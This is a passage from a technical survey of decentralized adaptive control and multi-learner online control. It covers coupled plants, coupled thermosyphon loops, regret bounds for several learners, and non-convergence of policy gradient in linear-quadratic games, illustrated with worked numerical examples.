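where q measures how strongly a neighbour's reference model damps its errors. The local feedback must therefore grow with the number of neighbours and with the square of the coupling, but can be smaller if the reference models are well damped. Two first-order plants with l = 3 and reference models dx_m/dt = −x_m + r need a γ above 2.25. For this pair, the exact requirement is that γ plus the model's own decay rate of 1 exceed 3. This is the lower limit of the two-loop example again.

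Although the update rule estimates l, the designer needs an upper bound on l to choose γ. The coupling also has to enter where the control input does, as in Gavel and Šiljak's work. The theorem does not include unmodeled lags, so it allows values of γ that could destabilize a real loop.

Later versions allow nonlinear coupling and plants whose controllers measure only the output. In *Coordinated Decentralized Adaptive Output Feedback Control of Interconnected Systems*, Hovakimyan, Lavretsky and colleagues give every plant a neural network that partly cancels the coupling. The network's output is linear in the weights that adapt, and the controllers again share their reference models. The paper proves that the errors stay bounded, which is weaker than convergence to zero.

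Shared references would not help in the two-loop example. Both set points are zero, so x_mj is zero and gives each controller no information about its neighbour. The method is most useful when the plants follow large, varying commands with small errors.

### A few messages during the transient

Even with shared references, the errors can become very large before they vanish. Narendra simulated two coupled second-order plants, each unstable by itself. The coupling coefficients were 1.15 and −1.15, and the targets were sinusoids of amplitude 5 and 2.5. In some runs, each controller sent its plant's state to the other whenever the tracking error reached a threshold. The receiving controller used the actual state when it had one and the reference value otherwise.

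| When a controller sends its state | Overshoot, plant 1 | Overshoot, plant 2 | Messages sent in 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 8.35 | 4.53 | 100,000 each |
| Error of 1 or more | 8.56 | 4.80 | 75 and 85 |
| Error of 5 or more | 13.28 | 9.20 | 11 and 5 |
| Never | 68.55 | 57.03 | none |

Without coupling, the overshoots were 5.12 and 2.80. The coupled controllers needed fewer than a hundred messages each to do nearly as well as with constant communication, and they sent most of them in the first part of the run. With six plants, the overshoot in the first plant was 33.4 with messages at every step and 40.8 with 313 messages.

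Without communication, the six-plant system did far worse. Narendra concluded that the strictly decentralized scheme was important in theory but not practical, although its errors eventually converge to zero. Proving convergence does not guarantee an acceptable transient, and this long-standing problem gets worse here as the number of plants increases.

The stability proof still holds when controllers occasionally exchange messages. The same Lyapunov function decreases whether a controller uses its neighbour's reference or the neighbour's actual state, so the controllers can switch between them at any time. Narendra assumed that messages arrive instantly and without noise, and named communication delay as an open question.

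Communication also cannot remove the limit that the actuator lags impose. Suppose each controller in the two-loop example receives its neighbour's state continuously, knows the coupling exactly, and subtracts 3 times that state from its control signal. When the two plants move together, the total feedback is k + 3, which must still stay below 9.8, so k must now be below 6.8. The lower limit on k falls to zero, which helps. But k would still reach 10 with either leakage of 0.001k or a dead zone of 0.1, so both would still fail.

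### Coupled thermosyphons

Recent theoretical work still uses update rules that can only raise the gain. A thermosyphon is a closed loop in which fluid, heated at the bottom and cooled at the top, circulates without a pump. Engineers use thermosyphons to remove heat from nuclear reactors, solar installations and computer servers. Strong heating can make the flow chaotic. Loops that touch exchange heat and momentum.

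Dey and Wu (2025), in *Decentralized Disturbance Rejection Control of Triangularly Coupled Loop Thermosyphon System*, studied three such loops arranged in a triangle. Each has a flow speed x, a horizontal temperature difference y and a vertical temperature difference z. The local controller measures y and applies −ky, with

dk/dt = αy².

Apart from the constant α, this is the update rule of the one-gain loop. They derived explicit lower bounds on the gains, above which the three loops are globally stable. If the designer doesn't know the parameters needed to compute these bounds, the update rule searches for suitable gains, starting from zero. In simulation, the magnitudes of all nine states fell to 10⁻¹² or less within 30 seconds of switching the controllers on, and raising α from 0.8 to 2.5 shortened the transient.

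Dey and Wu (2026), in *Stability Analysis of Decentralized Adaptive Control of Laterally Coupled Multi-Loop Thermosyphon System*, extended the result to any number of loops in a row. The heating of each loop enters through its Rayleigh number R, and γ is the strength of the momentum exchange, assumed to lie between 0 and 1. Their condition for stabilizing gains to exist is

γ(largest R / smallest R − 1) < 1.

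With γ = 0.5, for example, the most strongly heated loop may have up to three times the Rayleigh number of the weakest. If all the loops have the same R, any k above R is sufficient, and the same argument gives this bound for a loop without neighbours. A loop with R = 25 between two loops with R = 55 needs a gain of at least 28.4 when γ = 0.1. The strength of the heat exchange does not affect the bounds.

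The neighbours act on x and z, while the controller acts on y. High gain still works because the exchange depends on differences between the loops, so a fast loop speeds up a slow neighbour and is slowed down in return. If the coupling in the two-loop example were 3(x₂ − x₁) instead of 3x₂, and likewise for the other plant, the stable range for equal gains would remain 0 to 20. Differences in heating matter because the Lyapunov function weights each loop's flow by its Rayleigh number, so momentum that passes to a more strongly heated loop can increase the function's value.

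The evidence is a proof and simulations, with no hardware tests. In the largest simulation, 30 loops had Rayleigh numbers between 25 and 55 and started in chaotic motion. The controllers brought all 90 states to rest in about eight seconds.

The basic proof assumes that the model is exact, with no disturbance and no lag in the heater or sensor. It shows that the states go to zero and that the gains stay bounded. The theorem is worded more strongly, as global stability of a single equilibrium with particular gains. That does not follow, because once the states are zero, the gains stop changing, whatever their values.

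To handle disturbances in the three-loop study, Dey and Wu added an observer to each controller. The observer estimates the disturbance so that the controller can subtract it. Their proof requires each loop's disturbance to be smooth and to depend only on that loop's states and on time. It also uses fixed gains that already satisfy the stability bounds, and the formula for the estimate contains the loop's Rayleigh number. The proof therefore does not cover gains that adapt because the Rayleigh numbers are unknown.

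One of the 2026 simulations shows why that case matters. Dey and Wu had the middle of three loops follow a sinusoid while its two neighbours, without control, remained chaotic. The middle loop tracked the sinusoid with a small but permanent error, which became much smaller when the neighbours were stabilized. They classed the result as stable tracking with bounded signals. But the update rule in this test raises the gain at a rate proportional to the squared tracking error, so a permanent error keeps the gain rising. Any higher gain is harmless in the model, but a real heater responds with some lag, which limits how high the gain can go before the loop becomes unstable. The neighbours' chaotic motion would then act as the persistent disturbance that drives the gain towards that limit.

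## Several online learners acting on one system

Several controllers can act on one system, as when separate programs move the control surfaces of an aircraft or competing power stations feed one grid. If the controllers learn online, updating their policies during operation to reduce their measured losses, each one learns from a state that the others are changing. Theorists have extended regret bounds to this case, but the bounds rely on assumptions about the whole group that no learner can check on its own.

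### Regret for a group

In *A Regret Minimization Approach to Multi-Agent Control*, Ghai, Madhushani and colleagues (2022) study learners that share one cost. They define multi-agent regret as the group's cost minus the cost of the best joint policy (one fixed policy per learner, chosen with hindsight).

Low regret for each learner separately does not guarantee low multi-agent regret. In their example, two learners choose numbers a and b at every step, and the cost is

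(a − b)² + 0.1(a² + b²).

Suppose both learners choose 1 at odd steps and −1 at even steps, which costs 0.2 per step. If one of them had always chosen 0 while the other kept alternating, the cost would have been 1.1 per step. Each learner therefore has negative regret by itself. But if both had always chosen 0, the cost would have been zero.

Ghai and colleagues fix this by giving each learner a linear cost with the same slope as the true cost at the learner's current choice. In the example, this slope is 0.2 at odd steps and −0.2 at even steps. Alternating still has a cost of 0.2 per step, but any fixed choice now has an average cost of zero, so each learner's regret is 0.2 per step. A learner with a sublinear regret bound could not keep alternating.

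The proof uses convexity. A convex cost lies on or above its tangent plane, so the group's excess cost is at most the gradient times the difference between its choice and the best joint choice. This product is a sum with one term per learner, and each term is that learner's regret on its linear cost. The multi-agent regret is therefore at most the sum of the individual regrets. Using linear costs doesn't change how plain gradient descent learners behave, because they use only the gradient.

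In a control problem, the state depends on past inputs, so each learner calculates what the recent cost would have been if it had used different weights and the others had applied the same inputs. This calculation is exact only if the others would not have reacted to the change. Ghai and colleagues rule out such reactions by requiring policies that depend on the disturbances and not on the state, such as disturbance-action controllers without their feedback term. Each learner observes the others' inputs after acting, so it can work out the disturbance.

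The plant must also stay bounded when no controller acts. If the plant is unstable, each learner must be given the stabilizing feedback that every other learner uses, so that it can treat all this feedback as part of the plant.

Ghai and colleagues compared the multi-agent method with the single-learner method of Agarwal and colleagues in simulations of ADMIRE, a model of an aircraft with more control inputs than it needs. Without an actuator failure, and with small learning rates, the two methods are essentially the same. When they forced the fourth input to zero under a random-walk disturbance, the control cost became extremely large with the single learner, while the multi-agent method stabilized the aircraft. The single learner evaluates its weights as if every actuator had followed its policy, which is wrong once an actuator fails. The multi-agent method uses the inputs the actuators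 actually applied. Its advantage therefore depends on accurate reports from the actuators, and could disappear if a jammed actuator kept reporting its commanded position.

### Learners with costs of their own

Barakat, Lazarsfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances*, let each learner have its own convex cost, which can change at every step. The plant is

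x(t+1) = A x(t) + B₁u₁(t) + … + B_N u_N(t) + w(t).

Each learner observes the whole state, knows A and its own B, and uses a disturbance-action controller with its own stabilizing feedback. Its regret is its cost minus the cost it would have incurred under the best fixed policy, given the same disturbances and the same recorded inputs from the other learners.

A learner that observes only the state can calculate x(t+1) − A x(t) − B_i u_i(t), which equals the true disturbance w(t) plus the combined effect of the other learners' inputs. The learner treats this sum as its disturbance and runs the single-learner algorithm. If it can also observe the others' combined input, it subtracts the effect of that input and recovers w(t).

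| Each learner observes | Main extra assumption | Comparison policies | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| State only | every input stays within a fixed limit | stabilizing linear feedback | N²√T |
| State and the others' combined input | the fixed feedbacks are also stable together | disturbance-action, same feedback | N√T |
| The same | costs also have a limited slope | disturbance-action, same feedback | √T |

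The table leaves out logarithmic factors, including powers of log N in the last row.

The powers of N depend on which signals grow with the group. In the first row, the learned weights multiply the apparent disturbance, which can grow in proportion to N. The slope of a quadratic cost grows with the state, which can also grow with N, so the two effects together give N². In the second row, the weights multiply only w(t), whose size does not depend on N, so the only remaining factor of N comes from the state. Limiting the slope of the cost removes that factor too, but excludes the quadratic costs that control engineers usually use.

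With these powers, ignoring constants and logarithms, ten learners that observe only the state need a run 10,000 times as long as a single learner's to reach the same bound on average regret per step. If they also observe the combined input, they need a run 100 times as long.

Barakat and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on √T in general. In their lower-bound example, the inputs have no effect on the state, so the example does not show whether regret must grow with N. They leave open whether the N² can be reduced when learners observe only the state.

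### Neighbours that react

The regret calculation keeps the others' recorded inputs fixed, even though a controller with feedback would respond to any change in the state. A small example shows the effect. Let

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u₁(t) + u₂(t) + 1,

where the last term is a constant disturbance. Controller 2 applies u₂ = −x. Learner 1 uses no feedback, learns one weight on the latest disturbance, and pays x² + u₁². Without learning, the state is multiplied by 0.5 per step with learner 1 alone, by −0.5 with controller 2 alone, and by −0.5 with both. All these loops are stable.

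Suppose learner 1 also observes u₂. If u₂ stays fixed, raising u₁ by one unit raises the settled state by 2. In operation, controller 2 offsets most of this change, so the state rises by only 0.67. Learner 1 has zero regret at u₁ = −0.57, where its loss is 0.41 per step. This is about a third more than the loss of 0.31 per step it would have at the best constant input, u₁ = −0.31, once controller 2 had responded.

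If learner 1 were given controller 2's feedback, it could include that feedback in its plant model, as Ghai and colleagues suggest for unstable plants, and find the better input. This would work as long as controller 2's feedback stayed the same.

The reaction can also make the loop unstable if learner 1 observes only the state. Its apparent disturbance is then 1 − x(t), because it includes u₂. With a weight M on the previous value, the loop becomes

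x(t+1) = −0.5x(t) − M x(t−1) + 1 + M.

The weight M acts as a feedback gain, as the model error did in the single-learner example. The loop is stable only for M between −0.5 and 1. The learner's calculation leaves out the reaction and gives a best weight of −0.8. At that value, the state changes sign at every step and its magnitude grows by 18 per cent.

Gradient descent would move M towards −0.8 and reach the stability limit on the way. Oscillations would then grow, changing the gradient and pushing M back up, so the result may be a lasting oscillation or repeated bursts instead of unlimited growth. If learner 1 had a correct model and could observe and subtract u₂, the loop would be stable for every M.

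### What keeps the inputs bounded

For learners that observe only the state, Barakat and colleagues assume that no learner's input ever exceeds a limit U. This assumption itself rules out unlimited growth. They call it restrictive and note that projection limits the learned weights but not the whole input, which also includes feedback on the state. The learning rate in the theorem depends on U, so the designer needs a value for U in advance.

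Showing that each loop is stable on its own is not enough to justify such a limit. In one of their examples, the next state is the sum of two inputs, and each controller applies −0.75x. Either controller alone shrinks the state by a quarter per step, but together they multiply it by −1.5. Stability can also be lost gradually as controllers are added. If the plant is x(t+1) = x(t) plus the inputs, and each controller applies −0.5x, up to three controllers are stable together. With four, the state oscillates without shrinking, and with five, its magnitude grows by half at every step.

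Controllers can also be stable together without each being stable alone. With A = 2, a controller that does nothing and another that applies −2x stabilize the plant together, but the first cannot do so alone. Barakat and colleagues need both kinds of stability when learners observe the combined input. Joint stability keeps the real state bounded, and they need individual stability for the comparison that holds the other learners' inputs fixed.

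For these learners, the paper derives the bound on the inputs instead of assuming it. Suppose the joint feedback halves the state at every step, the disturbance is at most 1, every input acts on the state with strength 1, and the state starts at zero. If all N learners keep their weights within the paper's limits, the state can never exceed 2 + 8N, whatever they learn. This bound is 10 for one learner and 82 for ten.

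None of the regret theorems shows that a group of learners can stabilize a plant. The first assumes bounded inputs, and the others assume feedback already designed to keep the whole group stable. With that feedback in place, learning can improve performance, but each learner has to use a feedback gain that suits the others.

Barakat and colleagues write that adversarial disturbances can represent unmodeled dynamics, but they assume a fixed bound on them. As in the single-learner theory, this assumption excludes actuator lags, because their effect grows with the control signal.

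### Learning rates and the number of learners

Adding learners can also make the learning itself unstable. Take the plant x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 1 plus the inputs, and let each of N learners adjust a constant input to reduce the same cost, x². Suppose the plant settles between updates. Each learner computes the gradient 4x and changes its input by −4ηx, where η is the learning rate. Since the settled state is twice the sum of the inputs and the disturbance, one round of updates multiplies it by

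1 − 8Nη.

With η = 0.1, this factor is 0.2 for one learner, −0.6 for two and −1.4 for three. The third learner makes the group unstable because each learner corrects the error as if it were acting alone. Projection would keep the inputs bounded, but they could swing between their limits. Each learner would show a fast, well-damped response if tested separately.

The theorem that gives N√T regret uses a learning rate of 1/(N√T), which shrinks as the group grows. For ten learners and 10,000 steps, the rate is 0.001. A designer who chooses the rate this way must know the number of learners in advance.

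Barakat and colleagues obtain a stronger result when all the learners share one cost that depends only on the state. Each learner's gradient is then part of the gradient of a single function, so the simultaneous updates amount to gradient descent on that function. Any single learner might still gain by changing only its own weights, but the average square of this possible gain falls as 1/T if the total change in the costs and disturbances over the run is limited. A disturbance that settles to a constant meets this condition, but a sinusoid that never stops violates it, and the bound then need not shrink.

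The learning rate in this result is 1/L, where L measures how sharply the shared function curves. In the example L is 8N, so this rate removes the error in one round, however many learners there are. But each learner must calculate its part of the joint gradient. Barakat and colleagues say it would be enough to know the shared cost, the past disturbances, the joint response of the plant and everyone's current weights. This is far more than one learner could measure locally.

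### When gradient learners do not settle

If the learners have different costs, their updates no longer follow the gradient of a single function and may not settle even with small learning rates. In *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (2019), Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues studied players that act on one linear plant, each with its own quadratic cost. Each player applies linear feedback and adjusts its gains by gradient descent on that cost, a method called policy gradient.

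The natural end point of learning is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies at which no player can reduce its cost by changing only its own policy. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that the players' gradients are all zero only at such an equilibrium. But the equilibrium may be a saddle point of the learning process, where small deviations shrink in some directions and grow in others. Players that start from random gains near a saddle point almost never converge to it.

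Two players with one gain each are enough to illustrate this. Let p and q be the distances of their gains from equilibrium, and let their costs nearby be ½p² + αpq and ½q² + βpq. Neither player can gain by moving alone from p = q = 0. With small steps, the learning follows

dp/dt = −p − αq and dq/dt = −q − βp.

Small deviations die out only if αβ is below 1. If α = β = 2, a deviation of p = 0.1 and q = −0.1 grows, because each player's gradient depends twice as strongly on the other player's deviation as on the player's own. Galatolo and Lippi require every eigenvalue of their learning matrix to have a positive real part. The corresponding matrix here has eigenvalues of 3 and −1, so it fails that condition.

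In one of the games that Mazumdar and colleagues simulated, the plant has two states and is stable without control. Its A matrix has the rows (0.588, 0.028) and (0.570, 0.056). Player 1's input acts equally on both states, but its cost weights the second state 100 times as heavily as the first. Player 2's input acts directly on only the second state, but its cost weights the first state about seven times as heavily as the second. Player 2's input affects the first state only weakly, through the 0.028 entry in A.

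Both players started near the equilibrium with a learning rate of 0.05. Their gains moved away from it and settled into a repeating cycle. Near the equilibrium, deviations in the most unstable direction grow by about 1 per cent per update. Averaging the gains over time does not recover the equilibrium. These cycles can persist however small the steps are, unlike oscillations in ordinary optimization, which usually come from steps that are too large.

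Mazumdar and colleagues estimated how common such games are by drawing 1,000 random A matrices for each of many settings of the costs and inputs. Depending on the setting, between 0 and 25 per cent of the games had an equilibrium that policy gradient would almost surely avoid. The rate was highest when the weight on one player's control effort was about 0.35. When player 2's input acted only on the second state, they report a rate of at least 5 per cent for every cost setting they tried. This is hard to reconcile with another of their searches, which found no such games in a range that appears to include one of those settings. The percentages come from small random systems, so they don't estimate the rate for real plants.

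Unlike Rohrs's loop, the plant here remains stable for each pair of gains along the cycles, because a pair that destabilized it would have infinite cost. The failure is in the learning, which never settles on a policy. The simulations also use the exact gradient of the cost over an infinite run, as if the plant came to rest between updates. On a running plant, the gains would change while the state was still moving, which would add the lag that caused trouble in adaptive control.

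The proofs of convergence assume more structure, such as a zero-sum game. In a zero-sum game, one player's loss is the other's gain, so α and β have opposite signs in the two-gain example and small deviations die out. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, had already proved that three projected methods with nested gradient updates converge globally. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) removes the projection by having a leader and a follower update in sequence. Zero-sum games are a good model of a controller facing a worst-case disturbance, but two controllers on one plant rarely have exactly opposite goals.

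For players with general costs, *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2024) cites a proof that natural policy gradient, which rescales each player's gradient, converges to the equilibrium. The proof covers plants with random noise and a finite time horizon. Without noise, the method may fail unless the designer chooses the initial policies and step sizes carefully. The paper says that the convergence of these methods is not fully understood in general.

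### Simulations with several learners

Barakat and colleagues simulated three learners on a plant with two states. Two of the inputs acted on the first state and one on the second. The learners had different quadratic costs, but all used a learning rate of 0.0001 and a memory of five disturbances. Each run lasted 500 steps. The average costs fell under constant, sinusoidal and random disturbances. Learners that could observe the others' combined input did slightly better, and the state oscillated less.

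These runs are weak evidence that learning helps. Both components of the state started at 6, so the average cost would fall with the fixed feedback alone. A run with the same feedback and no learning would separate the two effects.

A larger simulation, with five learners and eight states, varied how close the joint feedback was to instability. Performance worsened smoothly as the stability margin shrank and deteriorated near the limit. This supports reading the theorems above to mean that the quality of the fixed feedback determines how safely the group can learn.

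In all these experiments, including the aircraft simulation, the learners adjusted linear policies. The experiments therefore do not show what happens when several neural controllers update at once on a running plant. Ghai and colleagues' theory allows neural networks, but with more restrictions than for linear policies. Mazumdar and colleagues expect convergence failures in more complex settings too, and argue that actor-critic methods have the same problem because they follow the same average dynamics.

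Delay may set a more immediate limit. With the tracking-error rule, a single network of p hidden units had a delay margin of about 1/(γp) seconds. If N such networks act on the same state and respond to the same error, their corrections add up and the margin falls to about 1/(γNp) seconds. With γ = 1, one network of 100 units would tolerate a delay of about 10 milliseconds, while ten such networks on the same plant would tolerate only about 1 millisecond.
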